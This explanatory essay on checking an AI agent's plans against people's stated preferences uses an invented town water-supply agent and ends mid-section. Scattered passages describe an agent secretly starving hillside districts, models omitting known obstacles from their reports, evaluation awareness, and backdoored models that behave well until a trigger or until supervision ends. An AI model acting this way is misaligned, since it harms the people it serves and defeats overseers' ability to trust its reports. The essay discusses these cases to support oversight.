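# How to check that an AI agent's plans serve the preferences people have stated

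## What has to be checked

An AI agent is an AI system that chooses actions over many steps to pursue a goal. Checking its plans against stated preferences means finding out, before and while it acts, whether those plans will give people what they have said they want. The methods come mostly from software verification and the evaluation of machine-learning systems, and many of the definitions come from decision theory and the philosophy of mind.

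Agents now work for hours or days without a person following each step. By OpenAI's own count, its coding agents complete unaided 35% of research tasks that would take a programmer four to eight hours, up from 13% in March (reported by the technology site iXBT in *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач*, 2026). People cannot feasibly inspect everything an agent does in that time, as *Trustworthy AI Software Engineers* (2026) points out for programmers, so they have to base much of their judgement on the plan and on what they know about the agent that made it.

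### A water supply for ten years

Take an invented case. A town of 40,000 people wants an agent to run its water supply for the next ten years. After public meetings and a vote, the town council gives the agent three preferences:

- every person gets at least 50 litres a day;
- water bills rise by at most 3% a year;
- the reservoir never falls below 20% of its capacity.

The agent plans to replace the leakiest mains in the first three years, raise bills by 2.5% a year, connect a new borehole in the sixth year, and buy water from a neighbouring utility in any year when the reservoir is below 40% at the end of May. It expects supply never to drop below 90 litres per person per day, and the reservoir to reach its lowest level, 27%, in the eighth summer. After ten rises, bills will be 28% higher than today, compared with the 34% the limit would allow.

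The three items on the council's list are stated preferences, which are what people have said they want from the agent in words, rankings, votes or rules. The agent's goal is whatever its actions steer towards, which may differ from the stated preferences. A plan is the sequence of actions the agent intends to take to reach its goal, with their conditions and expected results. To predict those results, the agent needs a world model, a representation of how actions lead to results, such as how much water a new main saves or how households respond to a higher bill. The council is the overseer, the person, group or system that judges the agent's plans on people's behalf. Engineers or another AI system may help it.

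*From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (Zhu and Cai, 2026) describes an agent as a configured system with four parts: the trained model, the harness (the software that gives the model its tools, memory and permissions), the environment, and the delegator who sets the objective and grants authority. Changing only the harness can change what the model accomplishes. If the council tests a model in one control room and then connects it to different pumps with wider permissions, it has tested a different agent from the one it is using.

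### Two kinds of knowledge from the past

The agent's plan relies on what it has learned about the world from past data, such as rainfall records and pump failures, while the council's confidence in the plan relies on how the agent behaved over three wet years, when it ran the supply under supervision and stayed within every limit. The agent's knowledge of the world can be wrong even if the council's knowledge of the agent is right, and vice versa.

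Suppose the climate shifts, and the coming decade is drier than any of the sixty years of rainfall the agent learned from. The agent follows its plan exactly and buys water when it said it would, but the reservoir still falls to 14% in the eighth summer. The council had judged the agent correctly, but the agent was wrong about how much rain would fall. *Math for AI Safety* (Levine, 2026) gives a smaller case of the same failure. A drone has the friendly goal of delivering a pizza, but its map labels a highway as the destination, so it sets the pizza down in traffic.

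Now suppose that the agent's forecasts are good. In the fifth year a drought comes, and the agent calculates, correctly, that buying water would keep every household above 90 litres a day. Instead, it cuts the hillside districts to 35 litres, which keeps the reservoir high and the bills low. During the supervised years, a high reservoir, low bills and ample water for everyone had occurred together, so nobody on the council could tell which of them the agent was pursuing. Levine explains how this can happen. Many different settings of a large network fit the training examples perfectly but give different results elsewhere, and training produces one of these settings. A network that behaved well under supervision may therefore behave differently in use.

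Better rainfall data would have protected the reservoir but not the hillside districts. Simulating a drought might have exposed the agent's priorities, but it would not have corrected a wrong forecast. Simulation also has a weakness, because a model may recognize that it is being tested, which is called evaluation awareness. OpenAI observed more signs of this in GPT-6.2 Astra than in GPT-6 Astra, according to the system card quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*.

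### Defining an agent's goals and beliefs

Saying what the agent "was steering by" requires a definition, preferably of something measurable. *Can AI systems have free will?* (2026) uses a long-standing distinction from philosophy and computer science between beliefs, which represent what things are like, and desires, which represent a target state or rank such states. By these definitions, many AI systems have both. Some philosophers doubt that we are justified in attributing beliefs and desires to AI systems. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) surveys the competing theories and concludes that a wide range of them allow language agents (agents built around a language model) to have both, with a possible exception for theories that require an internal constitution like a human's. The council can leave that dispute open. To predict the agent, it needs definitions precise enough to compare with evidence.

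Levine gives a mathematical version. At each step the world is in a state *z* that the agent cannot see directly, such as the true rate of leakage. The agent receives an observation *x*, such as a meter reading, and takes an action *a*. Its world model consists of a rule *p* that links states to observations and a rule *T*(*z′* | *z*, *a*) that gives the probability of each next state *z′* given the current state and action. The agent's belief is a probability distribution over the hidden state, which it updates with every observation. Its policy is the rule it uses to choose each action based on everything it has seen and done so far. A plan with conditions is roughly a policy written out for people to read. Once the policy is fixed, the world model assigns a probability *Q*(*τ*) to every complete ten-year history *τ*.

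The goal can enter this picture in two ways. Economists use a utility function *u*, which gives each history a number, and they suppose that the agent chooses the policy with the highest expected utility:

E[*u*(*τ*)], with *τ* drawn from *Q*.

For the town, let *u*(*τ*) be 1 if all three limits hold for the whole ten years and 0 otherwise. The expected utility of a plan is then the probability, according to the agent's world model, that the plan keeps all three limits. The agent failed in the dry decade because its *Q* differed from the real odds, and in the hillside case because its *u* differed from the town's.

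Some theoretical neuroscientists write the goal as a probability distribution *g* over observations. The agent chooses actions that it expects to lead to observations that are unsurprising under *g*, and it gives extra value to actions that bring it information. Levine's example is a creature whose *g* is concentrated on a body temperature of 37°C. Being cold is surprising under *g*, so the creature puts on a coat. Apart from the value on information, this is the economists' picture with *u*(*τ*) equal to the sum of log *g*(*x*) over all the steps. But this utility depends only on observations, so an agent with such a goal would steer towards a gauge reading of 60%, and a gauge stuck at 60% would satisfy the goal as well as a reservoir with water in it.

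Nobody writes *u* or *g* into a modern agent by hand, so people have to infer them. They usually take what the philosopher Daniel Dennett called the intentional stance, attributing to the system the beliefs and goals that best predict its behaviour. But the same behaviour fits many pairings of a goal with a world model. If the water agent releases very little water in April, it may be protecting the reservoir for its own sake, or it may be protecting households from a drought it expects in August. An observer who knew the agent's goal could infer its belief. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) explains that observers of language models are often unsure of both.

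Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, state that there is no established method for reliably attributing goals to agents. They had a language model, GPT-OSS-20B, move through grids of open squares and walls towards a goal square. When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key and reached the goal in every run. When the researchers removed the door, the key had no use, but the model still picked it up in 17% of runs, and 75% of its mistaken moves were towards the key. Someone who had seen only the grids with a door could not have told whether the model fetched the key to open the door or because it was drawn to keys.

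The researchers then trained probes, small decoders that read particular facts from the network's internal activity. With these they recovered a coarse map of the grid and some of the steps the model was about to take. That is encouraging, but the task was much simpler than planning for ten years of rain and leaking pipes, because the model could see the whole grid at once and needed a few dozen steps at most.

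### Verification, testing and trust

Verification means establishing, by proof or by evidence of stated strength, that a claim about an agent or a plan is true. Engineers often use the word more narrowly, to mean checking whether they have built a system correctly. They use "validation" for checking whether they have built the right system. *Trustworthy AI Software Engineers* adds two checks for agents, on whether the agent's planning and tool use are appropriate and whether it represents its own uncertainty accurately. The council needs all of these checks. A plan that satisfies three badly chosen limits could pass verification in the narrower sense, but it is no use to the town.

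"Stated strength" matters because evidence varies so much. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) ranks the signals that can confirm an AI system's work in eight tiers. Sound proof checkers, which never pass a bad case, are at the top. Tests that a computer can run come next, followed by physical experiments and simulators. Expert human judgement is sixth, and the model's own judgement is last. Agents that prove theorems are reliable because they have a sound checker that takes few resources to run, which few other fields have. The town has hydraulic simulators and experts, but no proof checker.

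Testing is one source of evidence. Someone runs the agent or the plan on chosen cases and looks at the results. A test can reveal a defect but cannot prove that none exists. *Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems* (2026) draws from this the strong conclusion that testing is the only way to validate the properties of neural networks, so people can refute claims about an AI system's behaviour but never prove them. This argument applies less to the plan than to the network that wrote it. The network may be opaque, but the plan is a finite list of actions and conditions, and an engineer can sometimes prove things about such a list, given assumptions about the world.

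*Trust Between AI Agents* (2026) measures trust as a willingness to check less, using games where AI agents could pay to verify what a partner told them. After several games with a reliable partner, the agents checked that particular partner less. Without a summary of earlier games, they checked far more. The council will also check less after three good years, and it may be right to, but checking less adds no evidence about the plan. *Trusting Trust in AI Software Engineering Agents* (2026) examines what has to be true of an agent before people are right to rely on it for a particular job, and what evidence would show that, rather than how much trust people feel.

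An agent's own report is weak evidence that its plans serve people's stated preferences. Zhu and Cai call an agent's work verifiable only if people can check its success, its compliance with policy and its important side effects using evidence other than the model's own account. According to the system card that Mowshowitz quotes, GPT-6.2 Astra was more likely than GPT-6 Astra to omit known obstacles when reporting its work. For the council, this means reading the meters as well as the monthly summary.

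### Five claims in one

"This plan serves us" sounds like a single claim. It contains five, and any of them can be false while the others are true.

1. **People have stated their preferences rightly.** If the council writes "50 litres a person" and means it as an average over the town, a district on 20 litres a day can go unnoticed.
2. **The agent follows the plan it shows.** The document describes purchases in dry years. Whatever process inside the agent opens and closes the valves may be working to something else.
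3. **The results it predicts are right.** The rain, the leaks and the neighbouring utility's prices have to behave roughly as the world model has them.
4. **Those results satisfy the stated preferences.** A total rise in bills of 28% is acceptable if every year's rise is 2.5%, and breaks the limit if one year's is 6%.
5. **The agent will keep to this in conditions it has not yet met.** A severe drought or a burst trunk main may change what it does, as in the hillside districts.

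The claims need different evidence. Once the limits are exact, an engineer can check the predicted results against them on paper, which is the closest this work comes to proof. The accuracy of the predictions depends on the agent's knowledge of the world. To judge whether the agent follows the plan it shows, and will keep following it in a drought, people need knowledge of the agent. Neither kind of knowledge is enough to tell whether people stated the right preferences. Doubt about any claim makes the overall conclusion less certain, and how much less depends on how the claims combine.

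Zhu and Cai set out their own chain from the request to the outcome. It requires the person making the request to have the authority to make it, which the five claims leave out. The town may want the new borehole but have no licence to drill it. Zhu and Cai also distinguish the delegator from the people the agent's actions affect. Three villages downstream may depend on the river that fills the reservoir, and a plan can meet every limit the town has set while leaving the villages short of water. The villagers delegated nothing, so Zhu and Cai hold that they need their own ways to receive notice, object and obtain a remedy. The council has to decide whether to include the villagers' wishes in the stated preferences before anyone can check a plan against those preferences.

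## Stating the preferences so that a plan can be checked against them

The town council's three limits on water, bills and the reservoir came from public meetings and a vote. Before an engineer can check the agent's plan against limits like these, the council has to decide what kind of preference the limits should express, how exact to make them, and how to combine the wishes of people who disagree.

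### What people say, what they choose and what they would want

Suppose a householder says at a public meeting that she wants the lowest possible water bill. Every week she spends more on bottled water than on tap water, which suggests that she would pay for a supply that tasted better. She does not know that the pipe into her house is made of lead. If she knew, she would want the council to replace the pipe before spending anything on taste, even if her bill rose by 6%. Keeping her bill down would serve the first preference, improving the treatment works would serve the second, and digging up her street to replace the pipe would serve the third.

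Her stated preference is what she says at the meeting. Economists call the preference they infer from her shopping a revealed preference. Her informed or reflective preference is the one she would hold if she knew more and had thought it over.

To infer preferences from choices, an observer needs a model of how people choose. The most common one in machine learning is the Boltzmann model, as Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) explain in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*. It makes the probability of a choice *c* proportional to exp(*β* E[*U*(*c*)]), where *U* is the person's utility and *β* measures how reliably she picks the best option. At *β* = 0 she chooses at random, and at large *β* she almost always picks the best one. The model treats her mistakes as random, but people also make systematic ones. The householder's purchases, like an agent's behaviour, also fit several explanations.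 She may dislike chlorine, distrust the council or have got used to the bottles. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite a result that favouring simpler explanations does not solve this problem and cannot even rule out the absurd hypothesis that people are trying to get what they like least.

Reflective preferences are harder still to check against, because nobody has observed them. Someone has to predict what the householder would think after learning about the lead, and an agent that makes this prediction could use it to justify almost anything. A stated preference is at least public, and the householder can object if the council has written it down wrongly. Stated preferences are therefore the best basis for a check, but the other two kinds can improve them. The council can tell her about the pipe before it asks what she wants, and her bottled water is a reason to ask about taste.

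### From a wish to a specification

Suppose most people at the meeting agree that "there should always be enough water for everyone". Nobody can check a plan against that sentence. It has to become a specification, which means writing it so exactly that a plan either meets it or breaks it. The engineer will have questions:

- How many litres are enough?
- Does "everyone" include hotel guests and lodgers?
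- Does "always" mean every day, or on average over a year?
- Where does the council measure the water?
- What happens when a main bursts?

The council settles on this wording: "On every day of the ten years, each connection receives at least 50 litres for every resident registered there, measured at its meter. If a main bursts, a connection may receive less than this for at most 24 hours." An engineer can check the plan's forecasts against this requirement.

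The specification leaves out part of what people wanted. It omits the lodger who never registered, and it allows rusty water. It also allows a summer in which the hillside districts get 50 litres a day and the town centre gets 300, although many people who said "enough for everyone" probably meant that the town should share a shortage. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues explain that this happens because a preference only ranks options, without the reasons for the ranking. "Enough" and "fair" are what philosophers call thick concepts, which both describe and evaluate. Someone who understands "enough" can apply it to a person on home dialysis, who needs far more than 50 litres a day, even if nobody at the meeting thought of dialysis.

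The mathematical form of a specification also limits what it can express. Many agents learn from a reward function, which scores each step and adds up the scores. Suppose people want no district to have shortages two summers in a row. This summer's score can reflect that preference only if the description of the current state records whether the district had a shortage last summer. Temporal logic, a formal language for statements about order and timing, can express the rule directly.

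A single total also needs weights, which set how many litres a 1% rise in bills is worth. Some people have no answer to that, and Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite experiments showing that such gaps in preferences are real. Separate limits partly avoid the problem, because people who cannot make that comparison can often still say what they would refuse to accept.

### Wrong beliefs about the agent

People also leave things out because they are wrong about what the agent can do. Mechergui and Sreedharan (2024), in *Goal Alignment*, point out that people choose a goal by imagining how the agent will pursue it. Suppose the council believes that the agent can save water only by mending pipes, so it asks only that the reservoir stay above 20%. But the agent also controls the pressure valves, and the easiest way to protect the reservoir is to lower the pressure every night until the upper floors have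 no water. Asking the council whether that is all it wants would not help, because it never imagined that the agent could lower the pressure.

In their example, the owner of a household robot asks it for a cup of tea. The nearest leaves are poor, and the owner wants the good ones. The owner also suggests a plan: fetch the ladder, climb it, take the good leaves and make the tea. The owner does not know that the robot cannot climb ladders.

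In their formal version, a state of the world is a set of facts that are true. Each action requires some facts and makes others true or false. The owner's stated goal *Gᴴ* ("there is tea") is part of a fuller true goal *G\** ("there is tea, made with good leaves"). The stated goal is misaligned if the robot has any sequence of actions that achieves *Gᴴ* but not all of *G\**. Making tea with poor leaves is such a sequence. Mechergui and Sreedharan give an algorithm that works out the true goal from the owner's plan, even though the robot cannot carry out that plan:

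1. Simulate the owner's plan using the owner's beliefs about the robot. At the end there is tea, made with good leaves and water, and the robot has used a ladder. The true goal lies somewhere among these facts, because the owner believes that the plan achieves it.
2. Check whether the robot can achieve the stated goal. If it cannot, stop.
3. Check whether the robot can achieve every fact from step 1. If it can, use that plan and ask nothing, since the result must include whatever the owner wants.
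4. Otherwise, rank the unstated facts by how useful an answer about each would be. This depends on how likely the fact is to be part of the goal, and on how far the answer would help to show whether the robot can achieve the goal.
5. Ask about the top fact, for example "Would you mind if I didn't use the ladder?" If the owner minds, add the fact to the goal, and stop if the goal has become impossible. If the owner does not mind, drop the fact and check whether the robot can achieve the goal together with every fact it has not yet asked about. If it can, use that plan.
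6. Repeat step 5 until there is a plan or the goal proves impossible. If the questions run out first, plan for the facts the owner confirmed.

In step 4, the probability for each fact *f* is proportional to exp(−*β* |*C*(*πᴴ*) − *C*(*π_f*)|), where *C*(*πᴴ*) is the length of the owner's plan and *C*(*π_f*) is the length of the shortest plan that the owner would think achieves both the stated goal and *f*. For example, a plan that includes climbing a ladder is longer than making tea requires, which suggests that the owner also wants the good leaves.

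The tea problem took 4.2 questions on average. The researchers also tried 25 standard planning problems, removing one fact from each goal and introducing errors into the simulated person's beliefs. In 13 of the 25, the algorithm didn't need to ask any questions, because the robot could achieve everything the person expected. It saved few questions in small block-stacking problems, where it typically asked about six of the seven facts. The benchmark supplied the true goals, so every question got a correct answer, but a council might answer some questions incorrectly.

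The algorithm also needs an accurate account of what the person believes about the agent. The council could approximate this by having its members write down what they think the agent can do and sketch a plan of their own. In an earlier version of *Goal Alignment*, Mechergui and Sreedharan (2023) assumed that people care only about the final state. That would be a poor assumption for a water supply, since a full reservoir in the tenth year does not make up for dry taps in the eighth. The 2024 version notes that planners can turn conditions on the whole plan into conditions on its final state, such as "no household has ever fallen below 50 litres". Uncertain rainfall is harder to include because the method assumes that every action has a known result.

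### Three groups and three plans

The council also has to combine the wishes of different people. Suppose it is considering three plans. Plan A repairs the mains, plan B drills a borehole, and plan C buys water from the neighbouring utility. Three groups of 10,000 voters rank them differently:

| Group | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hillside | A | B | C |
| Riverside | B | C | A |
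| Town centre | C | A | B |

The town prefers A to B by 20,000 votes to 10,000. It prefers B to C, and C to A, by the same margin. This is a majority cycle, also called a Condorcet cycle. Whichever plan the council picks, there is another that two thirds of the voters prefer to it. If the council holds a vote between A and B and puts the winner against C, then C wins. If it starts with B and C, then B wins the first vote and loses to A. The person who sets the order of the votes can therefore choose the plan.

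In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that this kind of trouble goes beyond majority voting. Take any method that turns every possible set of individual rankings of three or more options into one collective ranking without cycles. It cannot meet all of these conditions:

- if everyone prefers one option to another, so does the collective ranking;
- the collective order of two options depends only on how people order those two;
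- no single person's ranking always decides the result.

The Borda count, which gives points for each place in a ranking, breaks the second condition. With 2 points for a first place and 1 for a second, plans A, B and C tie on 30,000 points each. Now someone proposes B2, which moves B's borehole a hundred metres, and everyone ranks it just below B. With 3, 2, 1 and 0 points for the four places, B now beats A by 60,000 points to 50,000, although nobody has changed how they rank A against B.

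Arrow's theorem allows for votes without cycles and for some voting methods being better than others. If people ranked three plans at random, about 9% of large electorates would have a majority cycle. There are no majority cycles if every voter's views fit a single scale, such as from cheap to expensive, and each voter likes plans less the further they are from that voter's favourite point on it. The theorem applies only to methods that use rankings, so it does not cover those that count how strongly people feel, though these need some way to compare one person's strength of feeling with another's. To check a plan, the council needs limits rather than a full ranking, and all three plans may satisfy them.

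Developers of language models have the same problem on a larger scale. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of answers, a reward model learns to predict their judgements, and developers train the language model to score well on it. According to *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026), this amounts to an unannounced voting rule, with known weaknesses such as sensitivity to near-copies like B2. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) reports that the resulting ranking is equivalent to a Borda count, and cites a 2025 result that the chance of a majority cycle approaches one as the number of people giving feedback grows. The 9% figure does not apply here, because a language model chooses among far more than three possible answers.

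Researchers have improved the voting rules. Hollender and Kraiczy showed in 2026 that reweighting the training objective can make the reward model follow unanimous preferences and any consistent majority ranking. The algorithm in *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (2026) reduces violations of both conditions and also works with incomplete rankings and cycles. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) shows how designers can build in social objectives other than maximizing total welfare, but people still have to choose the objective. The majority has no favourite among A, B and C, so none of these methods can find one.

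Deliberation can remove a cycle by changing people's rankings. Suppose people in the town centre rank the borehole last because they believe its water is hard, and a test then shows that it is soft. If they now rank C over B over A, plan B beats each of the others by 20,000 votes to 10,000. This works when people disagree about facts, but is less likely to work when their interests conflict. The people who come to meetings also may not be typical of those who stay at home.

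A written constitution sets rules that every plan must follow, such as "no district receives less than half the town's average". Zhi-Xuan and colleagues expect people to agree on principles more easily than on a ranking of every outcome, and they point to early projects in which members of the public helped write principles for a language model. But plans A, B and C may all comply with the constitution, so the town still has to choose among them. The rules also bind people who voted against them. *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects* (2025) gives the example of an AI assistant that refuses to buy meat for a user who has no objection to meat. If this is coercion, it comes mainly from whoever wrote the rules. The user might find another assistant, but residents who object to the town's rules can't switch, because there is only one water supply.

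The town would do best to combine these remedies. It can first agree on a few rules, then use meetings to correct factual mistakes, and then vote on the remaining plans by a method it announced before anyone knew who would win.

### Whose preferences, and of which date?

A ten-year plan outlasts some of the preferences behind it. People move in and out of the town, and children reach voting age. Language models have a similar problem. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) points out that their training relies on preferences from when developers collected the data. The plan may also change what people want. After four years of low water pressure, many residents may have given up gardening and say that they are happy with 60 litres a day.

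Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, describe a person by a state *θ*, which includes beliefs, tastes and emotions, and give each state its own reward function *R_θ*. An AI system's actions can change *θ* as well as the outside world. In one example, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories. He hates the first one and scores it −100, but it turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and he scores each later one +100. A system that maximizes the sum of Bob's momentary scores will convert him if it plans more than two steps ahead. Carroll and colleagues also prove, for a simple model with two possible states, that this kind of system has an incentive to change a person over a long enough period if the changed person would be sufficiently more satisfied in the long run.

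Using only people's initial preferences can also go wrong. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man wants above all to be a poet, even if it makes him unhappy. An assistant that serves this ambition makes him a poet and keeps him one, even though he now hates the life.

Carroll and colleagues compare eight ways to decide which preferences count, and find a weakness in each:

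| Preferences that count | Weakness |
|---|---|
| Those people hold at each moment | The agent gains by making people easier to satisfy |
| Those they hold at the end | Early objections count for nothing |
| Those they hold at the start | The agent ignores later changes of mind |
| Those they would have held without the agent | The agent cannot help people to improve their preferences, and may still influence them |
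| Those they hold at each moment, if the agent leaves them as they would have been without it | The agent may be able to do almost nothing |
| Those they hold now, looking one step ahead | The agent ignores long-term costs |
| One chosen set, such as reflective preferences | Someone has to choose it |
| Every set they might come to hold | Often only doing nothing passes |

The last option requires the plan to be at least as good as inaction according to every reward function the person might come to have. For a water supply, inaction would mean stopping the pumps, so the council needs a different comparison, such as its present staff running the system by hand. Some parts of the plan might then pass, such as mending leaks, which is an improvement whether people come to care more about gardens or about bills.

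*Constructive Alignment* (2026) argues that satisfying the preferences people express cannot show whether a system respected their wishes or shaped them. A survey in the tenth year that finds everyone content would therefore prove little by itself. The council can reduce the problem by recording when it set each limit and keeping the old limits on file. It judges the plan by the limits it set at the start, revises them every two years, and has someone other than the agent inform people and collect their views. If the plan meets the new limits but not the old ones, the council should find out whether the agent's actions led people to lower their demands. Two years is a compromise, because a shorter interval makes long investments harder to plan and a longer one binds newcomers to limits they never voted on.

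### The case against preferences as the standard

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues treat preferences as evidence of what people value, and think that preferences should not be the target at all. People construct their preferences from values and reasons, so preferences vary with the context and are sometimes incomplete. Expected utility theory explains how to satisfy preferences but not which ones are acceptable. Adding up many people's preferences can make matters worse. If most of the people who label training data do not notice some kinds of discrimination, the system will learn to overlook them too. In the town, the riverside and the centre could outvote the hillside and leave it without water.

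Their alternative is to align each AI system with standards that suit its role, and to have everyone with a stake negotiate those standards. For a water supply, these might require safe drinking water and put hospitals first. Some groups could have a veto. The researchers suggest one for copyright holders when most users would like a language model to copy published stories. Similarly, the three villages downstream, which have no vote in the town, could have a veto over plans that dry up their river. *Position: Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws* (2026) argues that even coherent and locally legitimate preferences often lead societies into dysfunction. It proposes a minimum standard based on what people aspire to when they reflect, such as honesty rather than validation.

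The main difficulty with both proposals is deciding who defines the standard. *Positive Alignment* (2026) asks when an AI system may resist a person's stated wishes for the sake of her long-term flourishing. It also asks whether individuals, communities, companies or democratic institutions should define flourishing. What people aspire to on reflection is also a preference, and the hardest kind to observe.

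People may also fail to agree on the standards. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues reply that designers can use norms people would agree to in a hypothetical negotiation, and that each party can run its own system if it hardly affects anyone else. Neither answer helps the town much. Someone would have to predict the hypothetical agreement, and the groups share one reservoir, so each group's system would affect the others. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also expect norms to be easier to agree on than a ranking of outcomes. This is more convincing, although they support it with reasoning rather than measurements.

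The dispute matters little to the engineer, who checks a plan against "the hospital never loses its supply" in the same way whether the rule came from a vote or from water industry standards. It has more effect on what the council asks people. Asking "What do you want from the water supply?" will bring in wishes about bills, while "What must a water supply never do to anyone?" is more likely to produce rules that protect the hillside. If the answers conflict, the council has to decide whether a majority can override such a rule, then write the decision into the specification. Otherwise the agent will in effect make that decision in the first dry summer.

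## How much a record of good behavior proves

Because the limits are exact, the council can check the agent's past actions against them. The agent kept every limit in all three of its supervised wet years, or 1,095 days. Most people would take that as a good reason to let it run the supply for the next ten years. How good a reason it is depends on how similar the two periods are, how many days the record covers, and whether an agent with the wrong goal would have behaved differently.

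### From past days to future days

The council's reasoning has three steps:

1. On all 1,095 days so far, the agent kept the limits.
2. Future days will be like past days in whatever affects the agent's behaviour.
3. So the agent will keep the limits.

The meter readings support step 1. In *Sceptical Doubts concerning the Operations of the Understanding* (1748), the Scottish philosopher David Hume asked what could support step 2. Bread had always nourished him, and he expected the next loaf to do the same. But his experience covered only the loaves he had eaten, at the time he ate them. He agreed that everyone relies on experience and that it would be mad not to, but he wanted to know what reasoning leads from the old loaves to the new one.

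Henderson, in *The Problem of Induction*, calls step 2 the Uniformity Principle and sets out Hume's argument roughly as follows:

- Every argument either works by pure reasoning or relies on experience.
- Pure reasoning can establish only what it would be contradictory to deny. There is no contradiction in supposing that nature will change its course, so pure reasoning cannot establish the principle.
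- Any argument from experience already assumes that the future will resemble the past, so using one to support the principle would be circular.
- There is therefore no argument for the principle, and no chain of reasoning from past cases to the next one.
- Without such a chain, the inference is not justified.

An engineer would be arguing in a circle if they told the council that the agent's record can be relied on because its past behaviour has always been a good guide to what it did next. That is another fact about the past, so it supports a prediction only if we already assume that the past is a good guide to the future.

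Philosophers have attacked most of these steps. Immanuel Kant held that we can know some things about the world through reasoning alone, including that events have causes. Others deny that an inference needs a chain of reasoning to be justified. According to Henderson, a significant number of philosophers accept that the problem has no solution. Hume thought that we expect the future to resemble the past out of habit rather than reasoning.

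David Armstrong, Laurence BonJour and John Foster offer a reply that is especially useful to the council. They argue that it is rational to infer whatever best explains the evidence, and that the best explanation of a long regularity is usually a law that will continue to hold. On this view, the council should ask why the agent kept the limits. If the best explanation is that it was trying to keep them, the record is a good reason to rely on the agent. But if a preference for a full reservoir explains its behavior in the three wet years equally well, the record is no reason to expect that it will treat the hillside districts fairly in a drought.

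### Rules that fit the same record

The twentieth-century American philosopher Nelson Goodman added that the same observations can support regularities that contradict each other. *Goodman's new riddle of induction* explains this with 1,000 green emeralds, which seem to confirm that all emeralds are green. A thing is defined as "grue" if someone has observed it before now and it is green, or if nobody has and it is blue. All 1,000 emeralds are therefore grue as well. If a generalization gains support from its instances, "all emeralds are grue" has gained as much as "all emeralds are green", but it predicts that the next emerald will be blue. So some generalizations gain no support from their instances.

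Logic alone does not favour "green" and "blue" over "grue" and "bleen", where "bleen" means blue if observed before now and green otherwise. "Grue" seems artificial because its definition mentions a time, but people who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" would have to mention a time to define "green".

The town has the same problem, because the agent's behavior on all 1,095 days fits both an agent that always keeps the limits and one that keeps them only while people supervise it and otherwise puts the reservoir first.

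Marcus Arvan, a philosopher at the University of Tampa, applies this to language models in *AI Is Too Unpredictable to Behave According to Human Goals*, an opinion article in Scientific American. He compares the rule "tell humans the truth" with the rule of telling the truth until midnight on 1 January 2026 and then, having gained power, lying. Until that moment every observation fits both. The date has passed, but anyone can write the rule again with a later one. His argument has four steps:

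1. People can put a model in an effectively unlimited number of situations, so the number of rules it might have learned is in effect infinite.
2. Tests cover a tiny share of those situations, and so do studies of the model's inner workings. No test has covered a model with real power over critical infrastructure, for example.
3. Whatever the evidence, infinitely many misaligned rules fit it as well as the aligned one does. (A misaligned rule is one that conflicts with what people want.)
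4. So nobody can tell whether a model has learned a misaligned rule until it misbehaves.

Arvan concludes that safety tests give only an illusion of safety. He thinks people can get adequate behaviour from AI systems only the way they get it from each other, through policing, deterrence and social practices.

Steps 1 to 3 are sound if the evidence is what a model has done in a limited set of situations. Step 4 follows if "tell" means "be certain", but a council needs to know how likely misbehaviour is, and having infinitely many bad rules does not make any of them likely. Suppose the council thinks there is a 90% chance that the agent will always keep the limits. It gives a 5% chance to the rule "turn against the town in the first year", 2.5% to the same rule for the second year, 1.25% for the third, and so on, halving every year. The infinitely many bad rules add up to 10%. Three years of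 good behaviour rule out the first three, leaving 1.25% for all the others. The chance that the agent is following a bad rule falls to 1.25/91.25, or about 1.4%.

Suppose there is a 10% chance that an agent follows the rule "keep the limits until supervision ends", and that otherwise it always keeps them. Three years of good behavior under supervision would leave that chance at 10%, and so would thirty, because the agent would behave the same way under either rule while supervised. How much a good record proves therefore depends on which bad rules are plausible.

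Arvan's own remedy has the same weakness as testing. An agent that has always responded to deterrence may be following the rule "respond to deterrence until 2030".

### Does the argument undermine all science?

The obvious reply to Arvan is that his reasoning would rule out knowledge of anything. For every future year, there is a theory that gravity will stop working in that year, and all these theories fit every measurement made so far. Physicists ignore them and rely on gravity when they plan spaceflights. Likewise, the infinitely many rival rules that fit an agent's past behavior should not by themselves stop us from relying on the agent.

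The reply answers the claim that test records tell us nothing, but it is weaker against the narrower worry that a trained model differs from gravity in ways that make some of the rival rules plausible. We know of no process that could have put a date into the law of gravity. Training, however, can make a model's behaviour depend on the date or the situation, and researchers have done this deliberately. *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025) describes experiments in which Hubinger and colleagues trained models to behave normally until a particular trigger appeared and then to pursue a harmful objective. The hidden behaviour could survive standard safety training. In some cases, training against it taught the models to recognize their triggers more accurately and so hide the behaviour better.

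These researchers put the hidden rule in the model on purpose, so their experiments show that a model can hold such a rule and that safety training may fail to remove it. The experiments do not measure how often ordinary training produces such a rule.

Goodman's puzzle also looks different for a neural network, whose natural categories may not be ours. We treat "green" as more natural than "grue" partly because we can see a stone's colour but not whether someone has observed it before. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 experiment that used probes to detect evaluation awareness inside a language model, Llama 3.3 70B. If a network already has the category "this is a test", a rule that depends on it is no more contrived for the network than a rule about green emeralds is for us.

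So the council has to take seriously a few rules the water agent might be following, such as "behave well when watched", but Arvan's argument does not show that the agent is probably misaligned. The much stronger claim that no procedure could certify an agent is about proof rather than test records.

### What a clean record says about the failure rate

Hume also asked why a hundred similar cases should support a conclusion that a single case does not. Statisticians can answer this if they assume that every case, past and future, has the same chance *p* of failure, independently of the others. The chance of no failures in *n* trials is then (1 − *p*)*ⁿ*. To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably consistent with a clean record, set this equal to 5% and solve:

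*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), which is about 3/*n* when *n* is large.

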